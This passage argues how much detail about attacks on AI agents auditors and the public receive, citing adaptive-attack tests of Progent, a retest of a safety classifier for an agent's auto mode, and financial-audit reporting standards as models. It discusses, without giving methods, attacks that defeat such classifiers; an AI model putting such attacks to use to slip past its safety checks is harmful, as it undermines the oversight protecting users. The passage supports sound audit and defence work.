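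Auditors need the details of a test to judge how hard it was. An auditor told only that Progent had "resisted an adaptive attack" couldn't know that the attack in Narisetty and colleagues' test was probably weak. Financial auditors have a strong rule for such cases. If a company restricts an auditor's work, then under the PCAOB's standard the auditor can't give an opinion on the company's controls, and must say so or withdraw.

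Sharing attacks with auditors is risky because every additional reader could leak them, and an audit firm that holds attacks on many products becomes a valuable target itself. The company usually pays the auditor, so access doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Some firms may also lack the expertise to learn much from the details. These are reasons to choose auditors carefully and limit how they store the attacks, but an auditor may still be unable to reach a sound opinion without seeing them.

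Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, kept a key finding about airport screening from the TSA's own leaders. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. By that principle, a company can publicly explain how its classifier works while withholding the exact text that defeats it.

Accountants write different reports for different readers. According to the US Department of Labor, a SOC 2 Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and results, but only people with enough knowledge of the system may use it. A SOC for Cybersecurity report is suitable for anyone. It must include the accountant's opinion but need not include the tests behind it. A public report on an AI agent could safely also include the error rates, the test conditions, the type of fault and whether the company has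 fixed it. These details don't give an attacker a working method, and without them the public has to take the auditor's opinion on trust.

Sometimes the auditor should have access to attacks that the developer can't see. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode's classifier was informative because it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen.
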